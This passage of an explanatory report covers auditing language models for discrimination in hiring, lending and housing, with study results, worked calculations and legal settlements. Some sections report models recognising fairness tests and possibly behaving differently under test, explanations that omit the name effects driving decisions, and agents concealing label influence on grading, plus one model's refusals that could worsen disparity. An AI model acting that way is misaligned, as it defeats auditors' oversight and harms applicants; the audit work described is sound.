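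The two studies are compatible if language was the detail that mattered most in Singapore, since Chen and Xiao held it constant. The models Chen and Xiao tested were also fairly small, and most shortlisted every candidate, so those models had no disparity to measure. A model's ability to guess someone's background is therefore weak evidence that it discriminates. An auditor has to check whether the guess, or the detail behind it, changes who gets selected.

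When a model scores Mandarin speakers higher, it may be impossible to tell whether the cause is the language skill itself or an inference that the candidate is Chinese. A disparate-impact claim does not depend on the answer. If the higher scores lower Indian applicants' selection rate, the employer has to justify them, which would be difficult if the job does not involve speaking Mandarin. Dialect raises the same issue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier research in which dialect alone led models to make racially biased decisions.

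### A preference for AI-written applications

Many applicants now use language models to write their applications, and screening models seem to favor applications written this way. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had seven models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. When the models later compared the versions, most chose their own over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés.

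The choice of writing tool can also matter among people who all use AI. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, then had nine of those models score the letters. Letters by two small models that run on a laptop scored worst. The effect was much weaker when the screening model saw both the CV and the letter. In the worst combination of writing tools, about 2 of the 25 strongest candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the tool, roughly as many as changed places through random variation in scoring.

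Pagan and colleagues gave all candidates the same gender-neutral name, and swapping names would not have revealed the problem. They argue that it mainly affects people who cannot pay for better tools, a group that does not match any category in discrimination law. Who is affected is less certain, because the researchers had no data on who uses which tool. Someone without a subscription may be more likely to use a free chatbot than to run a model on a laptop.

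For this preference to produce a disparate impact, one protected group must use the favoured tool more than another. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women use it, and users are 60% more likely to be shortlisted, the top of Xu and colleagues' range. With everything else equal, the impact ratio for women is

(1 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 1.24 / 1.36 ≈ 0.91.

If 80% of men and 20% of women used the tool, the ratio would fall to 0.76. With an advantage of 23%, the bottom of the range, the ratio could not fall below 1 / 1.23 ≈ 0.81 even if every man used the tool and no woman did. The preference could therefore contribute to an adverse impact, but would rarely cause one without other disparities. Employers can also weaken the preference with simple changes. Xu and colleagues cut the models' preference for their own writing over human writing by 17% to 63% by telling the model to ignore who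 or what had written the résumé, or by combining its vote with those of smaller models.

### Why the test is still worth running

Outcome data have the opposite weakness, because they show a disparity but not its cause. Before Gaebler and colleagues changed any names, the women, Black applicants and Hispanic applicants in their real Texas data received GPT-3.5's top score more often than men and white applicants. The researchers could not tell whether the model favoured these applicants or whether they were better qualified. Only the matched versions showed that names and pronouns were affecting the scores.

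Title VII normally requires identifying the practice behind a disparity, and a matched-profile test can do this for any detail the tester can change. The result also helps the employer choose a remedy. The employer can hide names if they cause the gap, but has to look for another cause if they make no difference.

Auditors can use the same method to test neutral preferences. Instead of changing the name, they can add a career gap, replace one university with another of similar standing, or rewrite the prose while keeping the facts. For example, Tan and colleagues varied only the language on a résumé, and Pagan and colleagues changed only the writer of the letter. Each test measures how much one detail affects the chance of selection. Auditors can then use real applicant data to find how common that detail is in each group.

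In the career-gap example, the matched test would show that a gap lowers an applicant's chance of advancing by 40 percentage points. The application records would show that gaps are 30 percentage points more common among women than men. Multiplying the two gives 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, which is the difference between the selection rates of 56% for men and 44% for women.

Results from real résumés will seldom be this clear. Career gaps tend to occur alongside part-time work and fewer promotions, and a model may react more strongly to the combination than to each detail separately. Auditors are also limited to testing the details they think of. If those details explain 4 points of a 12-point gap, the other 8 could come from an untested preference or from real differences in qualifications. To find more details to test, auditors can compare the résumés of rejected women with those of the men who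 advanced.

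## Testing lending and housing uses

Auditors can use matched applications to test a lender's or landlord's model much as they would an employer's, but there are more outcomes to measure. Lenders set a loan's price as well as deciding whether to approve it, and they later learn whether the borrower repaid. A housing chatbot can disadvantage people without anyone rejecting them, by showing them different neighbourhoods from those it shows others.

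### How credit differs from hiring

A loan applicant can do well on one outcome, such as approval, and badly on another, such as interest rate, loan amount or credit limit. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that minority borrowers have worse access to mortgages than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same bank and loan officer, but pay almost the same for their loans. Where lenders use automated underwriting, the gap in access is smaller and the gap in cost is slightly larger. An auditor who checked only approvals would miss the larger gap in cost.

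The four-fifths rule is also a weak test of mortgage approvals, because lenders approve most applications. Lenders denied only 6.5% of the 2,067,993 applications from 2018 used in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024). A lender that approves 95% of white applicants could approve just 76% of Black applicants and still pass with an impact ratio of 0.80, despite denying Black applicants almost five times as often. Auditors should therefore compare denial rates as well.

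Federal law requires mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their race and ethnicity but forbids them to base decisions on either. Auditors of most other lenders have to estimate applicants' race. A matched-profile test avoids this problem because the researcher assigns the race. But its invented applicants never repay or default, so testing whether a price difference reflects risk requires data on real loans.

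### The 2024 mortgage experiment

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran the first matched test of language models as mortgage underwriters. They took 1,000 real applications from 2022 and made six copies of each, one for each combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They gave GPT-4 Turbo one copy at a time, with details such as income, debts and property value, and asked it whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps.

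The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and quoted them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For applicants with credit scores around 654, the gaps widened to 13.3 and 0.47 percentage points.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of the study, gives separate figures for eight models from that period. The table shows five of them, with impact ratios calculated from the approval rates.

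| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio | Average rate, white | Average rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 0.57 | 4.42% | 4.89% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 0.88 | 5.54% | 5.78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 0.91 | 4.38% | 4.73% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 1.00 | 4.59% | 4.68% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 99% | 1.00 | 4.17% | 4.40% |

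Only GPT-3.5 Turbo fails the four-fifths rule, but the figures for Claude 3 Opus leave out its refusals. It answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, and its refusals often cited the mention of race in the application. If a lender treated each refusal as a rejection, this safeguard against discrimination would make the disparity worse. The approval rates would be about 84% for white applicants and 55% for Black applicants, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.66.

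### Equal approvals at unequal prices

Llama 3 70B approved 99% of both groups, so an audit of approvals would find nothing wrong. But it quoted Black applicants an average of 4.40% and white applicants 4.17%. The monthly payment on a 30-year loan of amount L at a monthly interest rate r is

L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−360).

A $334,000 loan, the average in the mortgage records, has monthly payments of about $1,673 at 4.40% and $1,627 at 4.17%. The Black borrower would pay about $45 more a month, or roughly $16,000 over the life of the loan.

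As with salary advice, the average difference between matched applicants tells an auditor more than a selection rate based on an arbitrary cut-off.

Prompting a model to avoid bias can equalise loan approvals without equalising interest rates. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared, but the interest-rate gap shrank only from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Telling it to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

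These prompts stated the applicant's race, which a real lender would leave out. When the researchers instead used names associated with Black or white Americans, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap fell to 1.3 points and its rate gap to 0.10 points. When they used cities with large or small Black populations, the rate gap was 0.06 points and approvals did not differ significantly. The results for names and cities are a better guide to what might happen in practice.

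### Checking prices against repayment

Bowen and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo the details of 1,000 real mortgages, including actual credit scores, and checked its suggested rates against whether the borrowers later fell at least 30 days behind on payments.

When given no information about race, the model suggested rates averaging 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers. Disparate-impact law addresses this kind of gap because it comes from applying the same rule to everyone. The gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.055 points after the researchers adjusted for credit score, debt relative to income, and loan size relative to home value. A lender could cite those factors as its justification, since borrowers with lower credit scores did fall behind more often. The auditor would still have to look for a less discriminatory alternative.

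When the prompt included the borrower's real race, Black borrowers' rates were 0.43 points higher even after the same adjustment. The researchers argue that this extra charge would not maximise a lender's profits, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often. But their evidence for equal risk is weak. About one borrower in ten fell behind, and the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from roughly 7 points lower for Black borrowers to 9 points higher. The sample also contains only approved loans. Even if the charge were profitable, that would not help a lender defend it, because setting prices by race is disparate treatment either way.

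### What later lending tests found

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open-weight models from mid-2024 on 197 simulated mortgage applications. When the prompt contained a full application and stated the applicant's race, all five charged Black applicants more than white applicants on average, by 0.05 to 0.32 points. An auditor who gave Command R only a credit score and the applicant's race would have got the direction of the gap wrong. With that prompt, the model charged Black applicants 0.97 points less than white applicants, but with the full application it charged them 0.23 points more.

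A model can also favour one group on approval and another on price. With the short prompt, Mistral's model quoted higher rates to Black applicants with poor credit scores but was more confident about approving them.

More recent tests have found that names have little effect on approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. It approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only the white applicant was approved in 12 pairs, and only the Black applicant in 10. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 percentage points in favour of Black names to 0.7 in favour of white names. So the test would probably have detected a gap as large as GPT-4 Turbo's 1.3 points. Two other models, from Meta and Alibaba,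 also treated the groups alike. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* found no significant name effect on lending in five newer models.

Neither study asked for an interest rate, so neither could have found a disparity like Llama 3 70B's. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) had models choose one of five interest-rate tiers as well as approve or decline. It tested two models and found no significant lending differences after correcting for multiple comparisons. But it used only 12 loan profiles, so changing the decision on one profile would change a group's approval rate by 8 points. The equal approval rates in recent tests are encouraging, but there is much less evidence on price, and none of these experiments measured credit limits.

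It is also unclear how well the results apply to real lenders. Bowen and colleagues do not expect banks to use off-the-shelf language models for mortgage underwriting, and Cook and Kazinnik say that letting a language model decide loans is not standard practice. There appear to be no public figures on approvals, prices or repayment by race from a lender that uses a generative model to make loan decisions. The online platform that Coots and colleagues studied used a conventional model, but it shows what such records could contain. For each of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, it logged whether it approved the loan and the amounts and rates it considered, including for applicants it declined and those who turned down its offer.

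### Turning a list of neighbourhoods into a number

Steering means guiding people towards different neighbourhoods because of race or another protected trait, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits it. Investigators traditionally test for it by sending two people of different races, with similar finances and needs, to the same estate agent and comparing the homes they see. With a chatbot, a researcher can make the same request many times and change only the user's race.

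The answer is a list of places, which the researcher has to convert into something measurable. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, do this in three steps:

1. They ask for five ZIP codes, repeat the request 20 times for each group, and calculate how often each ZIP code appears.
2. They attach census figures to each ZIP code, such as income, poverty and the percentage of residents who are Black.
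3. They calculate whether the places a model recommends to one group differ from those it recommends to another.

An opportunity index combines seven census measures to compare economic conditions across neighbourhoods. Each measure is expressed as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below average. Higher income, rent and home ownership raise a neighbourhood's score, while higher rates of poverty, unemployment, public assistance and single motherhood lower it.

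For example, a simplified index could take a ZIP code's standardized income and subtract its standardized poverty rate. Suppose a city's ZIP codes have an average income of $60,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000, and an average poverty rate of 18%, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Northside has an income of $80,000 and a poverty rate of 10%, so it scores 1 + 1 = 2. Southside has an income of $50,000 and a poverty rate of 26%, so it scores −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. If 80% of white users' recommendations are for Northside and the rest are for Southside, their average score is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1.5) = 1.3. If 40% of Black users' recommendations are for Northside and the rest are for Southside, their average score is −0.1.

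The choice of measures affects the result. High rent raises a neighbourhood's score but is hardly an advantage to a tenant on a tight budget. The index also leaves out school quality, which many families care about and which an auditor could add using test results. Reporting each measure separately shows more clearly what users would gain or lose.

Two neighbourhoods can also have the same index and very different residents. To measure racial steering directly, the researchers rank ZIP codes by how often the model recommends them and by their percentage of Black residents, then compare the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if they match exactly and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation measures how consistent the pattern is, not its size, because a ZIP code recommended slightly more often than another still ranks above it. If a model keeps giving the same few ZIP codes,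 there may be too little variation to calculate a correlation, as happened with Gemini for some white users.

An auditor could calculate an impact ratio by counting how many users in each group receive at least one ZIP code from the top quarter of the index. If 70 of 100 white users and 49 of 100 Black users do, the ratio is 0.70. This is a useful summary, but a steering claim does not depend on it, since changing recommendations because of a user's stated race is disparate treatment.

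### Open-ended advice and a fixed list of homes

In 2024, Liu and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, using 168,000 prompts to ask GPT-4 about renting and buying homes in ten American cities. The model steered Black and white users towards neighbourhoods where their own race was the majority, and often steered people with housing vouchers, a government rent subsidy, towards areas with less opportunity. When the prompt didn't mention race, its recommendations were closest to those for white users.

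Samad and colleagues, all at the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, extended the test to seven models in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York, and collected 20,160 responses. When the prompt gave only the user's race, in each city at least one model steered Black users towards areas with more Black residents, and at least one steered white users towards mostly white areas. The same pattern held for Hispanic users in every city except Houston.

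Adding preferences, such as a short commute or a safe and walkable area, usually increased the number of models that steered. This is surprising, because knowing a user's preferences should make race less useful for recommending a place to live. The direction was inconsistent for Hispanic users, however, and the usual pattern for Black users did not hold in Houston, so developers cannot assume that results from one city apply elsewhere. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

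In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) found almost no disparity when models had to choose from a fixed list. Lo created 150 fictional New York renters, each with a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, three recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic were given 120 real listings. Changing the renter's name or mentioning a housing voucher made no significant difference in 47 of 48 comparisons of rent, commute and other results. The one exception favoured voucher holders, by about $28 a month. Another 105 comparisons, of the neighbourhoods around the recommended homes, showed no significant differences.

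The models gave everyone poor recommendations. For 39% of recommendations, the list contained another home with a shorter commute, at least as many bedrooms and a lower rent, typically by $900 a month. Equally poor advice isn't steering, although the extra rent would be a bigger problem for poorer households.

The two results are compatible. Lo's models ranked homes they were given by stated needs, while those in the earlier tests had to decide which parts of a city might suit someone. Lo also used newer models and mostly signalled race through names instead of stating it, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Lo warns that the finding does not extend to open-ended searches or to finished products, which also select the listings the model sees. A housing website could reduce the risk by having the model rank homes that match the user's stated criteria, but it would still need to check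 how it selects those homes.

### Tenant screening and rental enquiries

Researchers have included rental decisions in broader tests of language models since at least 2023, when *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* asked whether a landlord should accept a schoolteacher with a rather low income. The prompt stated the teacher's age, race and gender. One variation added that the ideal tenant would be "a clean-cut, all-American type", to test whether a landlord's coded language changed the answers.

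In a task from *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), a model rates a rental application from 0 to 100. The applicant earns $60,000, has a credit score of 680 and has not missed a rent payment in five years. The title states the study's main finding, but a lower rating loses someone a home only if it falls below the landlord's cut-off or a competing applicant's rating. An applicant this strong might pass under every demographic description, so an auditor should also test borderline applications.

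Discrimination can also happen before anyone applies. *Social Bias or Social Desirability* (2026) asks models how likely they would be to invite a person to view a flat, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compares their answers with people's. An invitation is a sensible result to count as favourable for a chatbot that handles rental enquiries, but it is not the only one, because landlords who discriminate often do so without refusing outright. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), audits since the 1980s have found that Black renters more often heard about fewer available homes or received less information.

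To test a leasing chatbot, an auditor could send matched enquiries that differ in the applicant's name, the dialect, or whether they mention a housing voucher. The auditor would record whether the chatbot says the flat is available, offers a viewing, and quotes the same rent and deposit. The enquiries should arrive close together, since the flat may go to someone else between them.

There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on a leasing chatbot in use, but a lawsuit shows why one would be useful. In 2023 Open Communities, a fair-housing group in Illinois, alleged that an automated leasing assistant had told voucher holders that the landlord, Harbor Group Management, would not accept their housing vouchers. The group argued that this disproportionately excluded Black renters, and the parties settled in early 2024. If a chatbot applies such a policy to everyone, testers can detect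 it by mentioning a voucher in the enquiry, but not by changing only the renter's name.

### The SafeRent and Earnest settlements

The two best-known settlements over scoring systems in housing and lending did not involve open-ended generative models. SafeRent Solutions gives landlords a score that predicts how reliable a tenant will be. In 2022, Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers sued the company in federal court in Massachusetts. They argued that the score relied heavily on credit history, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. They also argued that it did not account for vouchers paying much of the rent.

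SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge gave final approval in November 2024. For five years, the company may not give landlords nationwide a score for voucher holders unless an independent organisation has validated it. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided how much the score had lowered Black and Hispanic applicants' chances.

In July 2025, Massachusetts's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's underwriting model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be turned down or get worse terms. The office also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and said that Earnest had failed to test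 its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires the company to adopt written policies for overseeing its models and to test them for unfair lending outcomes. Unlike the monitoring arrangements at the lender Upstart and at Meta, the settlement has not produced a public series of measurements.

An applicant's college could cause a similar problem in a language model. Earnest's model received colleges' default rates as a separate input, which a lender can delete. A language model may already associate a college with its students' race or finances, so the lender would have to remove the college's name as well. When Cook and Kazinnik replaced the applicant's race in the full application with the name of a university, all five models gave graduates of Howard University, a historically Black institution, average interest rates 0.01 to 0.16 points higher than those for graduates of Brigham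 Young University. Brigham Young is a Mormon university, so race may not explain the whole gap. A lender that uses education in its decisions can run the same test with colleges of similar standing and check whether any differences help to predict repayment.

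## Checking whether the test itself produces the result

A language model can score the same application differently on different runs, and its scores can shift with the order of the candidates or the wording of the prompt. Any of these effects can create or hide a gap between groups in a matched-profile test, so an auditor has to check for them before trusting the result.

### Random variation between runs

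The noise floor is the difference between groups that a test would show through random variation alone. An auditor measures it by sending the model the same input several times. When Morla and colleagues did this for AgentFairBench, their benchmark of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, Claude Haiku returned the same score only 35% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, which they ran on their own machine with its randomness set to zero, returned the same score 97% of the time. Even that setting does not guarantee identical answers, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change a close decision. In one check, three identical requests produced two different decisions.

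The auditor also has to measure disparity and random variation in the same way. Morla and colleagues gave each profile six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two sexes, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores. In an early draft they divided this gap by the average difference between two runs on the same input, and took the result, about 2.4, as evidence of substantial disparity. Nearly all of that figure was an artefact, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are.

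The size of the artefact follows from a short calculation. Suppose names make no difference, and let F(x) be the chance that a score is at most x. A point x lies between the lowest and highest of k scores unless all k are at or below it, which has probability F(x)^k, or all k are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))^k. Adding up the remaining probability over every x gives the expected range:

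E[R_k] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected range is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six. The ratio is

2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25.

If a model's scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, two runs will differ by 4.5 points on average, and the highest and lowest of six will differ by 10.1. An auditor who divides the spread across six groups by the difference between two identical runs will therefore find a "disparity" ratio of about 2.25, even if the model ignores names. The ratio is 1.82 with four groups and 2.73 with ten.

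Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model advances a candidate 10% of the time whatever the name, two runs will give different decisions in 18% of cases. With six versions of the profile, the decisions will not all match in 1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% of cases, 2.6 times as often.

### What AgentFairBench found after the correction

Morla and colleagues now use the repeated runs to estimate how far apart six scores for the same profile would be by chance, and compare the spread across names with that estimate. The old method put 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt above the noise floor. The corrected method leaves 10. In most of those, the model's scores hardly varied between runs, so even a tiny spread across names looked large by comparison.

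The main analysis covers 34 combinations from four models, three of them made by Anthropic. In the 23 combinations with a usable noise floor, the median spread was 0.88 times what chance would produce. Only two combinations, both with Llama, clearly exceeded the floor.

Morla and colleagues ran a second test because a wide spread does not show that the model consistently favours any group. They shuffled the group labels within each profile thousands of times and recalculated each group's average score. If names don't matter, the gap between the real groups' averages should be similar to the gaps after shuffling. Neither of Llama's two wide spreads showed a consistent pattern in this test. Four other combinations did, all in hiring and one from Llama. In each, white men's names had the lowest average, between 1.4 and 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. In one, Claude Sonnet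 advanced 50.0% of the profiles with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77.

These results need replication because they come from 24 invented profiles and five names per group, so a few unusual names could produce the pattern. Another hiring combination fell just short of significance, with Black men's names lowest. But the two tests clearly measure different things, since an auditor who checked only the spread would have flagged two combinations with no consistent pattern and missed the four that had one.

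### Whether rating and ranking give opposite answers

Studies have found that language models favour minority applicants in some tests and penalise them in others. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) argues that the form of the question can explain some of this disagreement. He gave 14 models invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated requests one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants. When they ranked requests side by side, Black and white claimants placed about level, and Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions behind white claimants. These effects are small, but auditors testing the same models could have reported favouritism towards minorities or a penalty against them, depending on whether they used only ratings or only rankings.

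In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to three closed models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). For each field, they took 12 profiles from AgentFairBench and paired each one with the same 40 names. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked four profiles at once, with ties allowed.

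The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's. They made these four comparisons in each of three fields and three formats, and none of the 36 results was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In their main test, chosen before they collected data, the gap between Black and white names in hiring did not reverse between rating and ranking.

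Two gaps between Black and white names came close to statistical significance, and either would have reached it if it had been the only comparison. The models rated Black names 0.047 points higher in hiring (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074). Each gap is about half the one Lukk found. In hiring, the higher ratings made no practical difference to the yes-or-no decisions. The models shortlisted about 56% of candidates, with a gap of 0.2 percentage points between Black and white names.

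### What a null result can rule out

A test that finds no significant gap may simply have been too small to detect one. Auditors can check this in two ways.

The first check is to plant a disparity. The auditor adds a known handicap to one group's results and sees whether the analysis recovers it. Morla and colleagues used a dummy model that took 25 points from every Black woman's score, a gap that is easy to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran planted smaller disparities in their triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 and 0.19 of a planted 0.25, but when they planted 0.10 or 0.05, they could not distinguish the estimate from zero. Their analysis can therefore find a fairly large disparity, but this check alone cannot show whether one as small as Lukk's exists.

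The second is an equivalence test. The auditor chooses in advance the smallest gap that would matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. The end of the interval furthest from zero is the equivalence bound, the largest gap consistent with the data. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings as their margins.

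In their first hiring rankings, which used 150 sets of four candidates, they could not rule out a gap of up to 0.174 positions, large enough to include a penalty like Lukk's. Adding 600 sets lowered that bound to 0.052, inside the margin. They did not enlarge the lending and triage rankings, where they could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively. A ranking penalty as large as Lukk's could have gone undetected in either field, so they ruled one out only in hiring. For ratings, they ruled out an advantage as large as Lukk's in all three fields, though only narrowly in hiring, where the bound was 0.084 points.

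Even the exclusion for hiring is more limited than it sounds. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to collect the extra rankings after seeing the first result. The bound also applies to the comparison between Black and white names, whereas Lukk found a ranking penalty against Asian claimants.

It is also unclear why the reversal appeared in Lukk's study and not in theirs. When they gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models, both effects were in the direction he reported, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Something in the aid requests may produce the reversal. Allowing ties may also have removed differences that a forced ranking would have shown.

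A null result can also hide two effects that cancel each other out. *PopResume* (2026) separates the routes by which a person's group can affect a résumé score, such as qualifications or other details associated with the group. In 6 of 120 cases, the routes had substantial effects in opposite directions, so the total looked like no discrimination.

### The order of candidates and the mix of applications

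In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average. That advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the same rankings. Both estimates are imprecise, so the researchers conclude only that order mattered at least about as much as race or sex.

An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could therefore measure a racial gap larger than Lukk's from order alone. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided this by placing each group in each position equally often. An employer faces the same problem with real applicants if its software lists them alphabetically or by date of application. The employer can shuffle the list before each request or score applicants one at a time.

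Another error appeared in one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks. They reran some of the hiring ratings with reworded instructions to see whether the wording mattered, but their schedule accidentally attached Black names to weaker applications. With one new version, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with white names 3.43, which looked like a serious penalty. The same applications had already averaged 2.96 and 3.39 with the original wording. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording disappeared.

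Matched-profile tests are meant to give every group the same set of applications, but the sets still differed when the researchers tested only a subset of the profiles. An auditor can catch this mistake by checking that the sets match in every part of the analysis, not just the main one.

### When a model recognises the test

A set of four applications that are identical except for the names looks very much like a test for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the earlier requests and asked what each was for. The models identified every such set as a fairness test when given a list of possible purposes, and did so 89% of the time when they had to answer in their own words.

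The models also ranked all four candidates equally in each of these sets. Identical applications deserve identical ranks, and the instructions allowed ties. These ties do not show whether the models rank candidates fairly when the candidates differ. They may also have nothing to do with race, because the models tied every set in which the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood.

The way recognition is measured can also affect the result. The researchers disguised some of the racial comparisons by using applications of varying quality. When the models chose from the list of purposes, they called 70% of these disguised sets fairness tests, but they also chose that answer for 74% of sets in which every name came from the same group. When they answered in their own words, they called only 2% of the disguised sets fairness tests, so the list had evidently suggested the answer.

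Lukk found that disguising a test can increase the gap it measures. He asked models to divide $10,000 among several people requesting help. When the requests differed only in the names, most models split the money equally almost every time, and the average gap between white claimants and other racial groups was $36. When the requests also described different circumstances, with each group appearing equally often in each situation, the gap rose to $121, or about 5% of an equal share among four claimants.

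Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may detect a test and change their behaviour, they may have learned to respond this way from bias tests in their training data, or they may be right to treat identical requests equally. The ties in Vohra and Ravikiran's hobby sets fit the third explanation. But the models also described 89% of those sets as fairness tests, so the experiment cannot show whether the ties came from recognising a test or from the identical content.

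Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested how prompt wording affects the pronouns that six open models choose for people with a given physical attribute, such as long hair. When the prompt mentioned gender or read like a test question, the models became more likely to choose "they" and less likely to choose "he". In most of the models, changing the wording changed the pronoun in roughly half the cases. Wording that resembles published bias tests may be enough to cause this shift, even if the model does not detect that it is being tested.

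Audits of human employers face a similar problem. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a field experiment that sent four résumés to each job advertisement, cites evidence that audits measure less discrimination among employers who notice them. The researchers therefore approached most firms only once.

A null result from an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment in ordinary use. Requests that contain only one application are harder to recognize as tests, because there is no second copy to reveal the purpose. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to describe such requests in their own words, the models almost never called them fairness tests. For rankings, an auditor can vary the quality of the applications and rotate the names between them, so that a name's effect is visible only across many sets.

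### Anti-bias instructions in realistic settings

A company may respond to a disparity by adding an instruction to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such an instruction can work in a simple test but fail when the prompt contains the kinds of details an employer would include.

The researchers tested four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. Their main tests used real résumés for information-technology jobs, with names suggesting Black or white men or women. With a bare prompt, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. They then kept the instructions and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

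With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Gaps by sex were generally smaller and favoured women. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The gaps also depended on details that an auditor might not think to vary. The racial gap disappeared when Karvonen and Marks asked the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding, but returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that added that instruction after testing its prompt could introduce a disparity without realising it.

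Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. In one setting where Claude 4 Sonnet was biased, its decision changed with the candidate's name for 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between explanation and behaviour outside hiring. They asked coding agents to grade texts that all came from the same model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks to texts attributed to more capable models and mostly did not disclose the labels' influence. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

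Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models internally. They measured how a model's internal activity differed on average between prompts about Black and white people, and between prompts about men and women. While the model assessed résumés, they moved its activity to the midpoint of each difference. This usually kept gaps below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, although one model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by 3.7 points. An employer that rents a closed model cannot do this because it cannot access the model's internal activity.

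The models are now old and most of the prompts still lacked a full job description, so the exact gaps matter less than how easily they appeared. The results also limit what we can conclude from Vohra and Ravikiran's null findings. Their prompts contained no company description or hiring quota and asked only for numbers, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias under similar conditions.

### Choosing tests that make a system look fair

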